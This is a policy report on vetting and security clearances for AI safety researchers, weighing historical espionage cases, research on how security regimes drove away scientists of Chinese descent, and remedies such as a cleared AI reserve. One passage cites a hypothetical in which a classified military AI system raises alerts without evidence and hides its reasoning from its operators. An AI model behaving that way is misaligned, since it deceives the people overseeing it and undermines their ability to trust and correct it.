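Background investigators would have had plenty to examine. Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, report that the accused had travelled between the two countries 20 times in five years. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project there. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) adds that his online profile listed a role at a Riyadh venture capital firm. These ties could have led to a refusal under the clearance guidelines. But trips home and business contacts are common among foreign-born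 engineers, and they would not have indicated a plan to plant a recording device.

Securing the room would have been cheaper and more reliable than vetting. Prosecutors said Alfozan had no authority to enter it, and it had no camera until after staff found the device. Secure government facilities ban phones and other electronics from entire areas. If the company's government briefings had been classified, the rules would not have allowed them in an ordinary conference room.

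### Fuchs, and two cleared Americans

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 British officials let him work on secret atomic research, and he began passing it to the Soviet Union the same year. He became a British citizen in 1942, went to the United States with the British scientific mission and joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944. There he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers read Soviet messages that pointed to him, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

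Vetting did turn up evidence that Fuchs was a communist. The German consulate in Bristol had told the British police so in 1934, but officials gave little weight to a report from a Nazi source, and the atomic project badly needed physicists. The Americans then relied on British assurances instead of investigating him. Adjudicators today must resolve doubts against the applicant, so they would probably refuse him a clearance. But a shortage of experts, which AI also has, creates pressure to make exceptions.

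A rule limiting Los Alamos to US citizens would have excluded Fuchs. Applied to the whole bomb project, it would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942 and became an American in 1944. Limiting staff to the information they needed for their jobs would have done little to stop Fuchs, because he worked on the method for detonating the plutonium bomb, the most valuable information he passed on.

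Theodore Hall, a New Yorker who joined the Los Alamos laboratory at 18, gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s. A citizenship rule would not have excluded him, and a background investigation is unlikely to find much about an 18-year-old.

Ana Montes, an American, was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. Her vetting missed it, and she passed a polygraph in 1994. A colleague reported suspicions about her in 1996, but she kept her job until the FBI arrested her in 2001. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so logging copied files would not have caught her.

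The table gives a judgment on each case, assuming officials had applied the measure properly. The entries for Alfozan also assume that the allegations are true.

| Person | Citizenship rule | Background investigation | Limits and monitoring of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Would have stopped him | Would probably have missed the thefts | Would probably have stopped him early |
| Alfozan (accused, denies it) | Would have kept him off cleared work until he became a citizen | Might have led to a refusal over foreign ties | Would probably have prevented the recording |
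| Fuchs | Would have kept him out of Los Alamos | Would have stopped him if officials had acted on the warning | Little effect |
| Hall | No effect | Unlikely to have found anything | Little effect |
| Montes | No effect | Failed | Little effect on what she memorised |

The comparison suggests that access controls work well against people who copy files or plant devices, but much less well against people who carry secrets out in their heads.

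### Why a list of spies cannot give the risk

These cases cannot show how likely a foreign employee is to be a spy. Estimating that would require the total number of foreign employees and the number who spied, including those never caught. Public records contain neither figure for AI labs.

Suppose investigators have caught two spies among the foreign staff of several labs. If those labs employ 1,000 foreign staff, 0.2 percent of them are known spies, and if they employ 5,000, 0.04 percent are. If investigators catch only one spy in ten, the true rates are 2 percent and 0.4 percent. The same two cases are therefore consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.04 to 2 percent.

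Comparisons of foreign staff with citizens can also mislead, because investigators may look harder at one group. If 1,000 foreign employees and 1,000 citizens each include ten spies, and investigators find half of the foreign spies but only a tenth of the citizen spies, they will report five foreign spies and one citizen. Foreign staff will look five times as dangerous, although the risk is the same.

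The figures for the national laboratories come closer to a total, since the senators' letter gives a number of approved Chinese nationals, but how many of them took anything is missing. Officials discuss such cases mostly in classified sessions, so they may have better evidence than the public does. The Washington Times cites the CIA for the claim that Chinese espionage in the 1990s compromised secrets about every deployed US warhead. That shows how much damage spying can do, but not how common it was among foreign scientists. The best-known prosecution from that period, of the naturalised American scientist Wen Ho Lee, ended without an espionage conviction.

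Lists of spies also understate how much vetting prevents. They include people like Montes, whom investigators missed, but leave out would-be spies who were refused a clearance or never applied because they feared the investigation. Nobody knows how many of them there are.

Even a good investigation would turn away many innocent people if spies are rare. Suppose two of a lab's 1,000 foreign staff are spies, and vetting identifies 90 percent of spies but also wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 52 people, about 50 of them innocent. A ban on all foreign staff would catch both spies and exclude 998 innocent people. Whether either policy is worthwhile depends on what the spies could have taken.

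### Model access and test results

Vetting a safety researcher makes the most sense if she can copy a model's weights. Some safety researchers need to use the weights directly to study how a model works internally, and others prepare versions without safeguards for testing. One spy in such a job could give a foreign government the whole model.

Even for model weights, requiring two people to approve any copy would protect better than vetting. Suppose 30 people can each copy the weights alone, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy. The chance that at least one is a spy is about 3 percent. Vetting that caught half of all spies would lower it to 1.5 percent. Under the two-person rule, a theft would need two spies, and the chance of that is about 0.04 percent. This assumes that spies do not recruit each other and that nobody can get around the approval system, so the real advantage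 would be smaller. A lab could use both measures, and it would lose few researchers by vetting only 30 people.

A researcher who only sends questions to an unreleased model is a smaller risk because she cannot steal the weights and the lab can log what she asks. She could still tell a foreign government what the model can do, or save dangerous answers. The review of foreign contacts that Just Security proposes might be reasonable for tests involving weapons, but a full Top Secret investigation would add little protection for most other testing.

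Vetting adds least for someone who only reads test results. A spy who reads that a model succeeded at 30 percent of hacking tasks learns roughly what the developer may publish at launch anyway. A report is much more sensitive if it includes the prompts that got the model to explain a nerve agent, but the lab can remove them before sharing it. Vetting adds more when a report contains classified threat information.

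Labs can control what a researcher copies more easily than what she remembers. An engineer who helped develop a new training method can describe it over dinner without leaving a record. Vetting and the threat of prison may be the main protections against this kind of leak. The case for clearing the engineers who build a model is stronger than the case for clearing safety testers, because most testers know how the model behaves but not how the lab trained it.

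## What earlier security regimes did to scientists

Security rules can also drive away scientists who were never spies. Nobody has measured that loss in AI, but other fields offer some evidence. Histories of nuclear weapons and rocketry describe in detail what happened to a few famous people. Recent statistical studies follow thousands of ordinary scientists with ties to China, but they measure the effects of investigations and political tension, not of clearance rules.

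### Refugees on the atomic bomb project

In 1940 Army intelligence advised against giving secret work to Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. The government paid for their research on nuclear chain reactions anyway, because hardly anyone else could do it. When the United States went to war with Italy in December 1941, Fermi became an enemy alien and needed permission to travel between New York and Chicago for his work. Officials lifted the restrictions on Italians in October 1942, two months before Fermi started up the first reactor.

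Szilard came closer to exclusion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted a letter that October asking for Szilard's internment for the rest of the war. The letter was never sent, and Szilard became a citizen in 1943. He had been guarding nuclear secrets before the Army took an interest in them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, credit him with getting other physicists to withhold their results from publication, starting with a paper of his own in February 1940. One of the withheld reports showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

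Britain was just as flexible. Otto Frisch, an Austrian-born physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, had to be a British subject to join the British mission to Los Alamos in 1943, so officials naturalized him within about a week. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, would not change his citizenship because he planned to go home after the war, but Groves let him in anyway. American officials accepted Britain's assurances about the mission's members, including the spy Klaus Fuchs.

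J. Robert Oppenheimer was American, but his file worried security officers more than the files of many refugees. They held up his clearance because his wife, his brother and several friends had been communists. In July 1943, when he had been running the Los Alamos laboratory for months, Groves ordered them to clear him regardless of what they knew about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". They obeyed, but agents continued to follow him, open his mail and tap his telephone.

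Scientists whom General Groves could do without had more trouble getting cleared. Oppenheimer wanted David Bohm, one of his doctoral students at Berkeley, to come to Los Alamos, but security officers refused because of Bohm's communist politics. The Army then classified the calculations in Bohm's thesis, so he could not see his own work. He got his doctorate only because Oppenheimer assured the university that he had earned it. A safety researcher without a clearance could also lose access to her own work if the government classified a test she had designed.

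Groves could move quickly because he controlled both the project and its security, and he had a wartime deadline. Today the agency that wants an AI researcher, the investigators and the adjudicators often answer to different people. Officials also had a reason to trust refugees from Hitler in a war against Hitler, while a Chinese researcher who offers to test American models in 2026 has no such obvious proof of her loyalties. The wartime cases also involve some of the best physicists of the time, so they don't show how long an ordinary émigré chemist had to wait.

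### Qian and Oppenheimer lose their clearances

Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer, came to the United States in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and held a clearance from 1942. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question rocket scientists. He applied for US citizenship in 1949. The next year the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

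Qian could no longer do much of his research, and he decided to go back to China. Officials arrested him and began deportation proceedings, but refused to let him leave because of what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance in the Los Angeles area, until Washington released him in 1955 during talks with China about American prisoners. Within about a year he was leading China's new missile programme. Dan Kimball, the Navy's under secretary in 1950, later called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

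Qian's case is good evidence that one expert can matter a great deal to a rival country, but weaker evidence about clearances, because the government also jailed him and held him for five years, which no clearance rule requires. China would probably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied some to copy in the late 1950s. He might have gone home anyway, although his citizenship application suggests he planned to stay.

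Oppenheimer's case shows how much a clearance can depend on politics. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the bomb programme after the war, cleared him again in 1947. He advised against the hydrogen bomb programme in 1949. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its charges dealt mostly with his communist associations before and during the war, but one concerned the hydrogen bomb. After a four-week hearing in the spring of 1954, a panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his access, and the commissioners agreed by four to one.

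Officials had known most of the facts about Oppenheimer's associations since 1943. Groves, who had ordered Oppenheimer's clearance when he needed him, told the hearing that he would not clear him under the stricter standards of 1954. By then the government had other physicists who could advise on weapons, and many of them disagreed with Oppenheimer. In 2022 the Energy Department threw out the decision to revoke his clearance because the process had been flawed.

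Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested the revocation of Oppenheimer's clearance. He no longer advised the government, but he stayed in physics as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. No one knows how many other advisers became more cautious.

### Asian scientists and the weapons laboratories after 1999

Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American, lost his job at Los Alamos in March 1999 during an investigation into whether China had stolen warhead secrets. In December prosecutors indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, but they never charged him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors then dropped 58 counts in return for a guilty plea on one, according to a congresswoman's speech in the Congressional Record (2000).

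According to a popular history of Chinese Americans, no Chinese graduate student applied for the top postdoctoral fellowships at Los Alamos in February 2000, whereas about half of the ten finalists had been ethnic Chinese before the Lee affair. This was one small competition in one year. The campaigner Ling-chi Wang launched his boycott of the laboratories in March 2000, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). If both dates are right, students were staying away before he formally asked them to.

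The laboratories also lost people whose work was not secret. Feng Gai studied proteins connected with Alzheimer's disease at Los Alamos, and had to stay at home while the laboratory set up a new screening system for foreigners. The University of Pennsylvania hired him as a professor and gave him a new $400,000 laboratory.

Evidence about existing staff is mixed. In June 1999 the director of the Livermore laboratory said that none of its 7,000 employees had quit over the suspicions, although he was worried about morale (Los Angeles Times, 1999). A later Los Angeles Times article, *Case's Legacy Is Distrust in Scientific Community*, described early retirements and transfers from Los Alamos and other laboratories, and great difficulty in recruiting Asian scientists. Both accounts could be accurate, because the director spoke six months before Lee's indictment. People with mortgages and pensions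 may also put up with suspicion that a new graduate can avoid by not applying, in which case counting only resignations would miss much of a laboratory's loss.

There were other grievances besides Lee's treatment. Wang said a GAO report on the three weapons laboratories supported his complaints, but a Los Alamos spokesman said the report's salary comparisons ignored education and years of service. Some applicants may have stayed away because they expected lower pay or fewer promotions. Aaron Lai, a Taiwan-born climate researcher at Los Alamos, described strong past bias but said procedures for clearing Asian scientists had recently improved.

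### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and dropped the name in early 2022. Many of its targets were university scientists suspected of hiding links with Chinese institutions on grant applications. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed.

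*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, though 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

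The researchers surveyed a non-random sample for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a nonprofit set up in response to Chen's case, and people who felt strongly were probably more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that this and respondents' wish to give an expected answer would both exaggerate the Initiative's effect. Two earlier surveys gave similar results but may have had the same weakness. Respondents also gave other reasons for their unease, with 67 percent naming fear of investigations and 65 percent naming anti-Asian violence.

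The reasons people gave for avoiding grants apply most directly to clearances. Of the 445 people who planned to avoid grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and about two-thirds thought their work with Chinese colleagues would make them suspects. A clearance application asks for much more information about foreign contacts than a grant application does, and lying on it is a crime. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to avoid grants, and their greater fear of doing research explained the difference.

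People may act on such fears less often than they report them. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that applications for National Science Foundation grants fell by 28 percent among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17 percent overall, a gap of 11 points. Most of that period came before the Initiative. A lab with 40 citizens of Chinese descent who could apply for clearances would lose 18 of them if 45 percent refused, but about four if 11 percent did. A clearance is more intrusive than a grant, so the actual loss could be well above four. Even so, the earlier example of a 100-person lab may be too pessimistic in assuming an acceptance rate 30 points lower for foreign-born citizens.

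### Output, funding and careers after 2018

Studies of publication records don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began in 2018. It compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. The two groups' citations had followed similar trends before 2018. Afterwards, the first group's papers received about 10 percent fewer citations than expected, and the group published about 2 percent fewer life science papers.

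A 2 percent fall is small, about one paper every eight years for a scientist who publishes six a year. The fall in citations is larger but harder to interpret. The papers may have been worse, or other scientists may have avoided citing them, and the data cannot show which. The pandemic also disrupted research with China, although the decline began earlier, in 2019.

Few of these scientists had faced an investigation. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 people, equal to 0.6 percent of the group with Chinese collaborators. The effect was no larger at universities with publicly known cases than elsewhere. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, who said people had become unwilling to start projects with China and had lost equipment, students and lines of research as a result. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of the two had nearly closed their laboratory.

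According to the journal column *Pandora's Box*, NIH director Monica Bertagnolli later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the second, a difference of about 200 people. The losses were concentrated in fields that included engineering and computing.

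The study is a preprint and counts anyone who published nothing for three years as having left research. That would include a computer scientist still doing research at a company that keeps its work private. Many AI professors move to industry, so in AI this measure could badly overstate how many researchers left.

Many scientists protected themselves by changing subject, which partly made up for lost funding. Changing subject did not help early-career researchers, those of Asian descent or people in the most politically sensitive fields. Li and colleagues also found that it was associated with fewer citations. An AI researcher who moved from testing models' hacking skills to studying whether models answer honestly would still be doing safety work, but she would have to rebuild her expertise.

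Both studies measure the gap between two groups, which can exceed the loss to science as a whole. If an agency refused a grant to a scientist with Chinese co-authors and gave the money to one with French co-authors, the gap would widen even though total funding stayed the same. Clearance requirements would work similarly only if a qualified citizen were available to replace an excluded tester.

### People who change course before any rule applies

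In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used online CVs and publication records to study students as well as established scientists. They found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes after 2016, and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it infers ethnicity from names.

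Rules do not appear to have been the main cause. Many of the effects began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and earlier research found no rise in student visa refusals that could explain them. The effects also appeared among people with no professional ties to China and among probable Chinese Americans, whom the researchers identified by a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name. Graduate applications and enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students and scientists were reacting to perceived hostility. A clearance rule announced in hostile language could therefore deter eligible citizens, and so might a proposal that never became law.

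AI has so far kept attracting Chinese scientists to American universities. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (Wang, 2024) profiled 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 leading US universities. Nearly half of those appointed in 2024 worked on AI. About half of all the professors had started within the past seven years, which Wang took to suggest that older ones had left. But the study covers a single point in time, so it cannot count departures. Even if nobody left, a group of professors growing by 10 percent a year would have 49 percent recent hires after seven years.

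### How much security policy adds to departures

The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of a study by Xie and colleagues. Departures increased by 75 percent after the China Initiative began. By 2021, two-thirds of those leaving went to China.

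Some of that increase would have happened anyway. If the 75 percent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6 to 7 percent a year since 2010. At that pace about 1,800 would have left in 2021, so the actual figure was about 800 higher. The Initiative, the pandemic and anti-Asian hostility may each explain part of the difference. Xie and colleagues note that the number returning to China is very small compared with the population of Chinese-American scientists.

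China was also recruiting scientists. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, counts 31 scientists who returned to China from all countries in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The growth began long before 2018 and followed programmes that offered posts to returning scientists. The count covers selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so it misses most AI research. About 83 percent of Chinese citizens who had recently earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States were still there in 2023.

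Individual departures can mislead for the same reason. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him home. But CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* shows that some prominent returnees had been building ties with China for years. The quantum physicist Duan Luming resigned his chair at the University of Michigan in 2018, the year the Initiative began, but he had joined a Chinese talent programme in 2001 and had also been a professor at Tsinghua University since 2011.

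Scientists have continued to move to China since the Initiative ended. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists left American posts for jobs in China this year.

The United States still benefits from the work of scientists who leave. Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*, traced patents that cite the work of people with American doctorates. The US share of those citations falls from 70 to 50 percent after a scientist emigrates, but remains five times the destination country's share. This benefit depends on scientists publishing their work. An American lab could use a safety test that a former colleague published in Beijing or London, but people without clearance could not use one she had left in a classified file.

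### Weapons physics and AI safety

A physicist who lost a clearance in the 1950s lost access to all weapons research. The basic science was public, as Mark and Scher point out, but building a bomb took infrastructure on a scale only a state could provide. Oppenheimer could still run an institute for theoretical physics, but he could not study warheads there.

AI safety researchers have more choice about where to work than weapons scientists did, because private companies own the most capable models. Exclusion from government work therefore does less harm to their careers and to the field. But they also lose little by refusing to be vetted, so government work may be harder to staff than the weapons laboratories were.

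| | Weapons physics, 1940s and 1950s | Investigations since 2018 | A clearance rule for AI safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is shut out | People whom officials distrust | Scientists found to have hidden foreign ties | Non-citizens, then anyone refused after vetting |
| Can they know in advance? | Often not | Often not | Yes for citizenship, only partly for vetting |
| Similar work elsewhere | Almost none | Other topics, other funders or other countries | AI companies, universities and foreign institutes |
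| Evidence on effects | Individual cases | Surveys and statistical comparisons | No direct study |

How much choice researchers have depends on what the government classifies. If it put whole labs behind clearances, as Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed, a researcher without one would be nearly as cut off as an uncleared physicist was in 1954. Mark and Scher think that classifying private research would probably conflict with the right to free speech, and that courts would allow it only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. The government can restrict its own information and contracts much more freely.

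The recent studies could overstate or understate the effects of a clearance rule. Investigators can punish a scientist for a form she filled in years ago, whereas people choose whether to apply for a clearance, so clearances might frighten fewer people than the China Initiative did. But none of the studies includes an outright ban. A rule that excluded 30 of a lab's 100 researchers for their citizenship would have a far larger immediate effect on the classified work than the three-point gap in careers that Li and colleagues found.

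Most of the people in these studies work at universities and depend on federal money, and few could easily change employer. Staff at AI companies may respond differently. Flynn and colleagues cite Sim and Hong (2025), who found that highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the American private sector worked harder as tensions rose. They may have done so because they feared losing their jobs, which would not make them more willing to apply for a clearance.

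## Ways to clear or include more people

Most proposals for bringing more AI experts into classified work would clear American citizens faster or earlier. Only a few would help non-citizens, mainly by making some of the work unclassified or by basing vetting on how long people have lived in a country, as Britain does. The evidence comes from two studies of expert opinion, a few precedents and British practice. It is more useful for understanding how each remedy would work than for estimating how many people it would bring in.

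### What experts told two studies

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 study that LawAI wrote with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Cambridge ERA, considers whether the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days of an emergency. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and outside experts, and examined the hiring laws. In one of their hypothetical emergencies, a classified military threat-detection system starts raising alert levels without evidence and hides its reasoning from its operators. Most of the people who could find out why work outside the government, and they would need a clearance to examine the system.

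The study finds that, in general, most expertise lies outside government, though employers differ widely. AI companies have the most experts, but many of them are foreign nationals. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND have fewer AI experts, but many more of their staff already hold clearances. University researchers are scattered and often not citizens. Nonprofit safety researchers may be more likely to be citizens than staff at large technology companies, partly because small organisations can seldom afford to sponsor visas. This impression comes from interviews rather than a count. If it is right, a citizenship rule would exclude a smaller share of staff at independent evaluators than at the labs they check, though the evaluators would still need an agency to sponsor them for clearances.

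Interviewees also said that the government has no complete list of its own cleared AI specialists. An agency that needs help might not know that the right person works in another department.

LawAI and its partners counted only US citizens, and they acknowledge that this leaves out a significant share of the AI security experts in the country. They call for separate research on the drawbacks of the citizenship rule. The study is useful for working out how to mobilise citizens, but its recommendations would not help the 30 to 50 people in a 100-person lab who may not be citizens.

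In *AI Security Priorities*, a study led by RAND and the testing company Irregular, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked what would do most to protect AI systems. They invited 30 experts to an initial interview, and five accepted. They then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take. The researchers measured cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's importance by the effort it needed, then dividing again to allow for the number of groups already working on it.

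Government-backed background checks for staff with sensitive access ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness. The published top ten lists them tenth because the researchers merged some overlapping projects and rearranged the list. The checks scored 24.2 for importance, below the 35.2 scored by the tenth most important project.

Those scores depend heavily on a few top ratings. The researchers converted each rating from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 or 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. For example, ten raters would produce an average of 24.2 if two gave a 5, four gave a 4, two gave a 3 and two gave a 2. Without the two 5s, the average would be about 5. Workshop participants also disagreed about background checks more than about most projects. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that experts think vetting is urgent.

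The study offers some indirect support for clearances, because sharing intelligence about threats with the labs ranked second in importance. A lab can receive that intelligence in classified form only if some of its staff hold clearances. Irregular sells security services to AI companies and could profit from several of the study's recommendations, but its disclosure doesn't list background checks among them.

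Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to vet lab staff. The government could extend its clearance process to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could borrow parts of the process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. A lab could use the second approach for a green-card holder who works with model weights. They also warn that overly strict checks can slow research and make a lab less attractive to the best people.

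### Clearing people before the government needs them

LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, clear them in advance and call them up when needed. Reservists would keep their ordinary jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year. They would be special government employees, who can serve up to 130 days a year under lighter conflict-of-interest rules than ordinary officials.

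Clearing 200 reservists early would cost only about $1 million, based on LawAI's figure of just over $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance. Most of them would then be ready within days, instead of the 243 days a contractor's employee now waits on average.

Keeping them cleared would be harder. A contractor's employee who has had no access to classified information for more than 24 months needs a new clearance. If the same rule applied to reservists and the government called nobody up for two years, many of the 200 would have to apply again. Training them on classified material would probably avoid this, but it would need secure rooms and officials' time.

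The experts who know a failing model best are also likely to own shares in the company that built it. If 60 of the 200 reservists worked for that company, excluding them would leave the government with 140 people, none of whom had worked on the model at the company. LawAI suggests keeping such reservists out of certain decisions and granting waivers case by case. Either would let the government use their knowledge, but it would have to settle the terms before an emergency.

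The choice of agency would also affect who joined, even among people who would accept vetting. LawAI considered the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Several frontier lab researchers told the interviewers that they would be less likely to join a programme run by Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and the other work it does.

A reserve would mainly help citizens at companies and nonprofits that have no classified contract, since the government would sponsor their clearances directly. It would not help people whose employers refused to release them, and it would exclude non-citizens.

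During the Cold War, the United States kept a similar reserve, the National Defense Executive Reserve, whose volunteers came mostly from industry. The government could call them up in a national emergency but never did. According to LawAI, a 1983 report found low membership, patchy recruiting and training, very little money and no clear jobs for members to do. The reserve has been defunct since the end of the Cold War, though the law that allows it still stands. Its history suggests that the government could clear several hundred AI experts and still have no working reserve a decade later.

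### The reserve and the Tech Force in 2026

NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, ordered the government to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says only that the reserve will consist of "top non-governmental experts". According to *Speed over Caution*, a commentary on the memorandum, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, was assigned to set it up.

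OPM had 120 days, according to a guide by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, so the deadline was 3 October. By early December the government did not appear to have announced any members, a budget or a procedure for calling people up. This is only weak evidence that OPM has done nothing, since it could be recruiting quietly. If it had started clearing new members on the day of the deadline, those who waited the average time for a Top Secret clearance would not be ready until 3 June 2027. OPM could fill the reserve sooner with people who already hold clearances, but that would not add anyone to the cleared workforce.

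Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* points out that the reserve has no money of its own and no law behind it, so the next president could drop it. The advocacy group wants Congress to write a cleared reserve into the annual defence bill and fund it. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and lists clearance times among its practical problems. The reserve is untested, but it has a precedent in the Cold War's executive reserve, which had a lack of money among its problems too.

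The US Tech Force is a larger scheme with a broader purpose. *Federal Tech Force*, an article on 3L3C's company blog, describes a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years at $150,000 to $200,000 each, with the first starting as early as March 2026. In June, Executive Order 14409 directed OPM to expand the scheme's cybersecurity hiring. House members also proposed a trial that would bring Tech Force recruits into the Pentagon and judge them on skills, not credentials. It is unclear how many of the 1,000 have started work, or whether any of them test AI models.

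The current clearance process is poorly suited to two-year jobs. Someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on her first day and waited 243 days would spend a third of the job without it. She could do other work while she waited, or the government could begin vetting her before she started. LawAI found that independent researchers often lack the advanced degrees that federal recruiters look for, so skills-based hiring could also help AI safety.

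Some lab staff already work inside agencies. Small Wars Journal reports that cleared engineers from Anthropic are helping the NSA evaluate and harden commercial models. This gives the NSA access to people who know the newest systems, but it includes no independent researchers, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

### Interim clearances, priority cases and drug rules

Interim clearances can take several months off the wait, according to experts interviewed for LawAI's study. One said the Pentagon had recently begun issuing them within days or weeks. But some agencies rarely use them, and others restrict holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. If every agency gave interim holders access to the same Secret-level material, an AI company could at least plan who would work on a test.

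Officials grant interim clearances only if they have found nothing adverse, so people with few foreign ties probably get them fastest. A software engineer whose relatives all live in the United States might start within a month, while a naturalised colleague with parents in Shanghai might have to wait for the full investigation. Relying on interim clearances could therefore produce a team with little foreign experience, even if the government eventually cleared everyone who applied.

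LawAI also recommends a priority track for AI security specialists. It would have little effect on other applicants. About 12,000 cases were waiting for adjudication in March 2026, so putting 500 AI researchers at the front would add about 4 percent to the work ahead of everyone else. The track would not shorten the time investigators need to check a complicated foreign history, or the time federal hiring takes, which is usually three to six months even by the quickest routes. One of those routes lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to agencies but excludes companies, where most of the experts work.

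Past drug use is a smaller obstacle that agencies could reduce without changing the law. LawAI's interviewees said that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others overlook use from several years ago. Use within a year of applying often leads to a refusal. LawAI proposes shorter and more consistent waiting periods after drug use for AI security experts, with waivers when an agency states in writing that a mission needs the person. Federal law would still prevent waivers for current users.

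This would help citizens in places such as San Francisco, where recreational use is common, but nobody has estimated how many. LawAI does not examine whether to relax the rules for people who already hold clearances. A reservist in California would have to give up cannabis for as long as she stayed in the reserve, even in years when the government never called on her. That might deter some people more than a question about whether they used cannabis at university.

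### Work that needs no clearance

Limited Access Authorizations (LAAs) already let some non-citizens work on individual Secret-level projects. The government could make LAAs easier to get by dropping the requirement that no suitable citizen be available. That would help a lab keep, for example, foreign specialists on a Secret-level hacking test they had designed. LAA holders would still be barred from intelligence and nuclear weapons data.

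Many more people could use classified tests if officials wrote unclassified versions, with public tasks that measure roughly the same ability. Part of this approach can work, since Anthropic's engineers built a nuclear filter from a list that government experts had written at a lower classification level.

Officials would need to check the public version against the classified one. Suppose they run both on 20 models, and the classified test identifies five as dangerous. The public test flags four of those five, and also flags three of the 15 safe ones. A cleared team that relied on the public test to choose models for closer study would examine seven instead of 20, but it would miss one dangerous model. Officials would have to repeat the comparison as models improved, because the two tests' results might stop matching. Developers could also train their models to do well on the public tasks.

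Offering a public test alongside the secret one would help almost everyone without a clearance, including green-card holders, visa holders and foreign institutes. They could find mistakes in the public test and suggest better tasks. They still could not check the secret test or know which models it had caught that the public test had missed.

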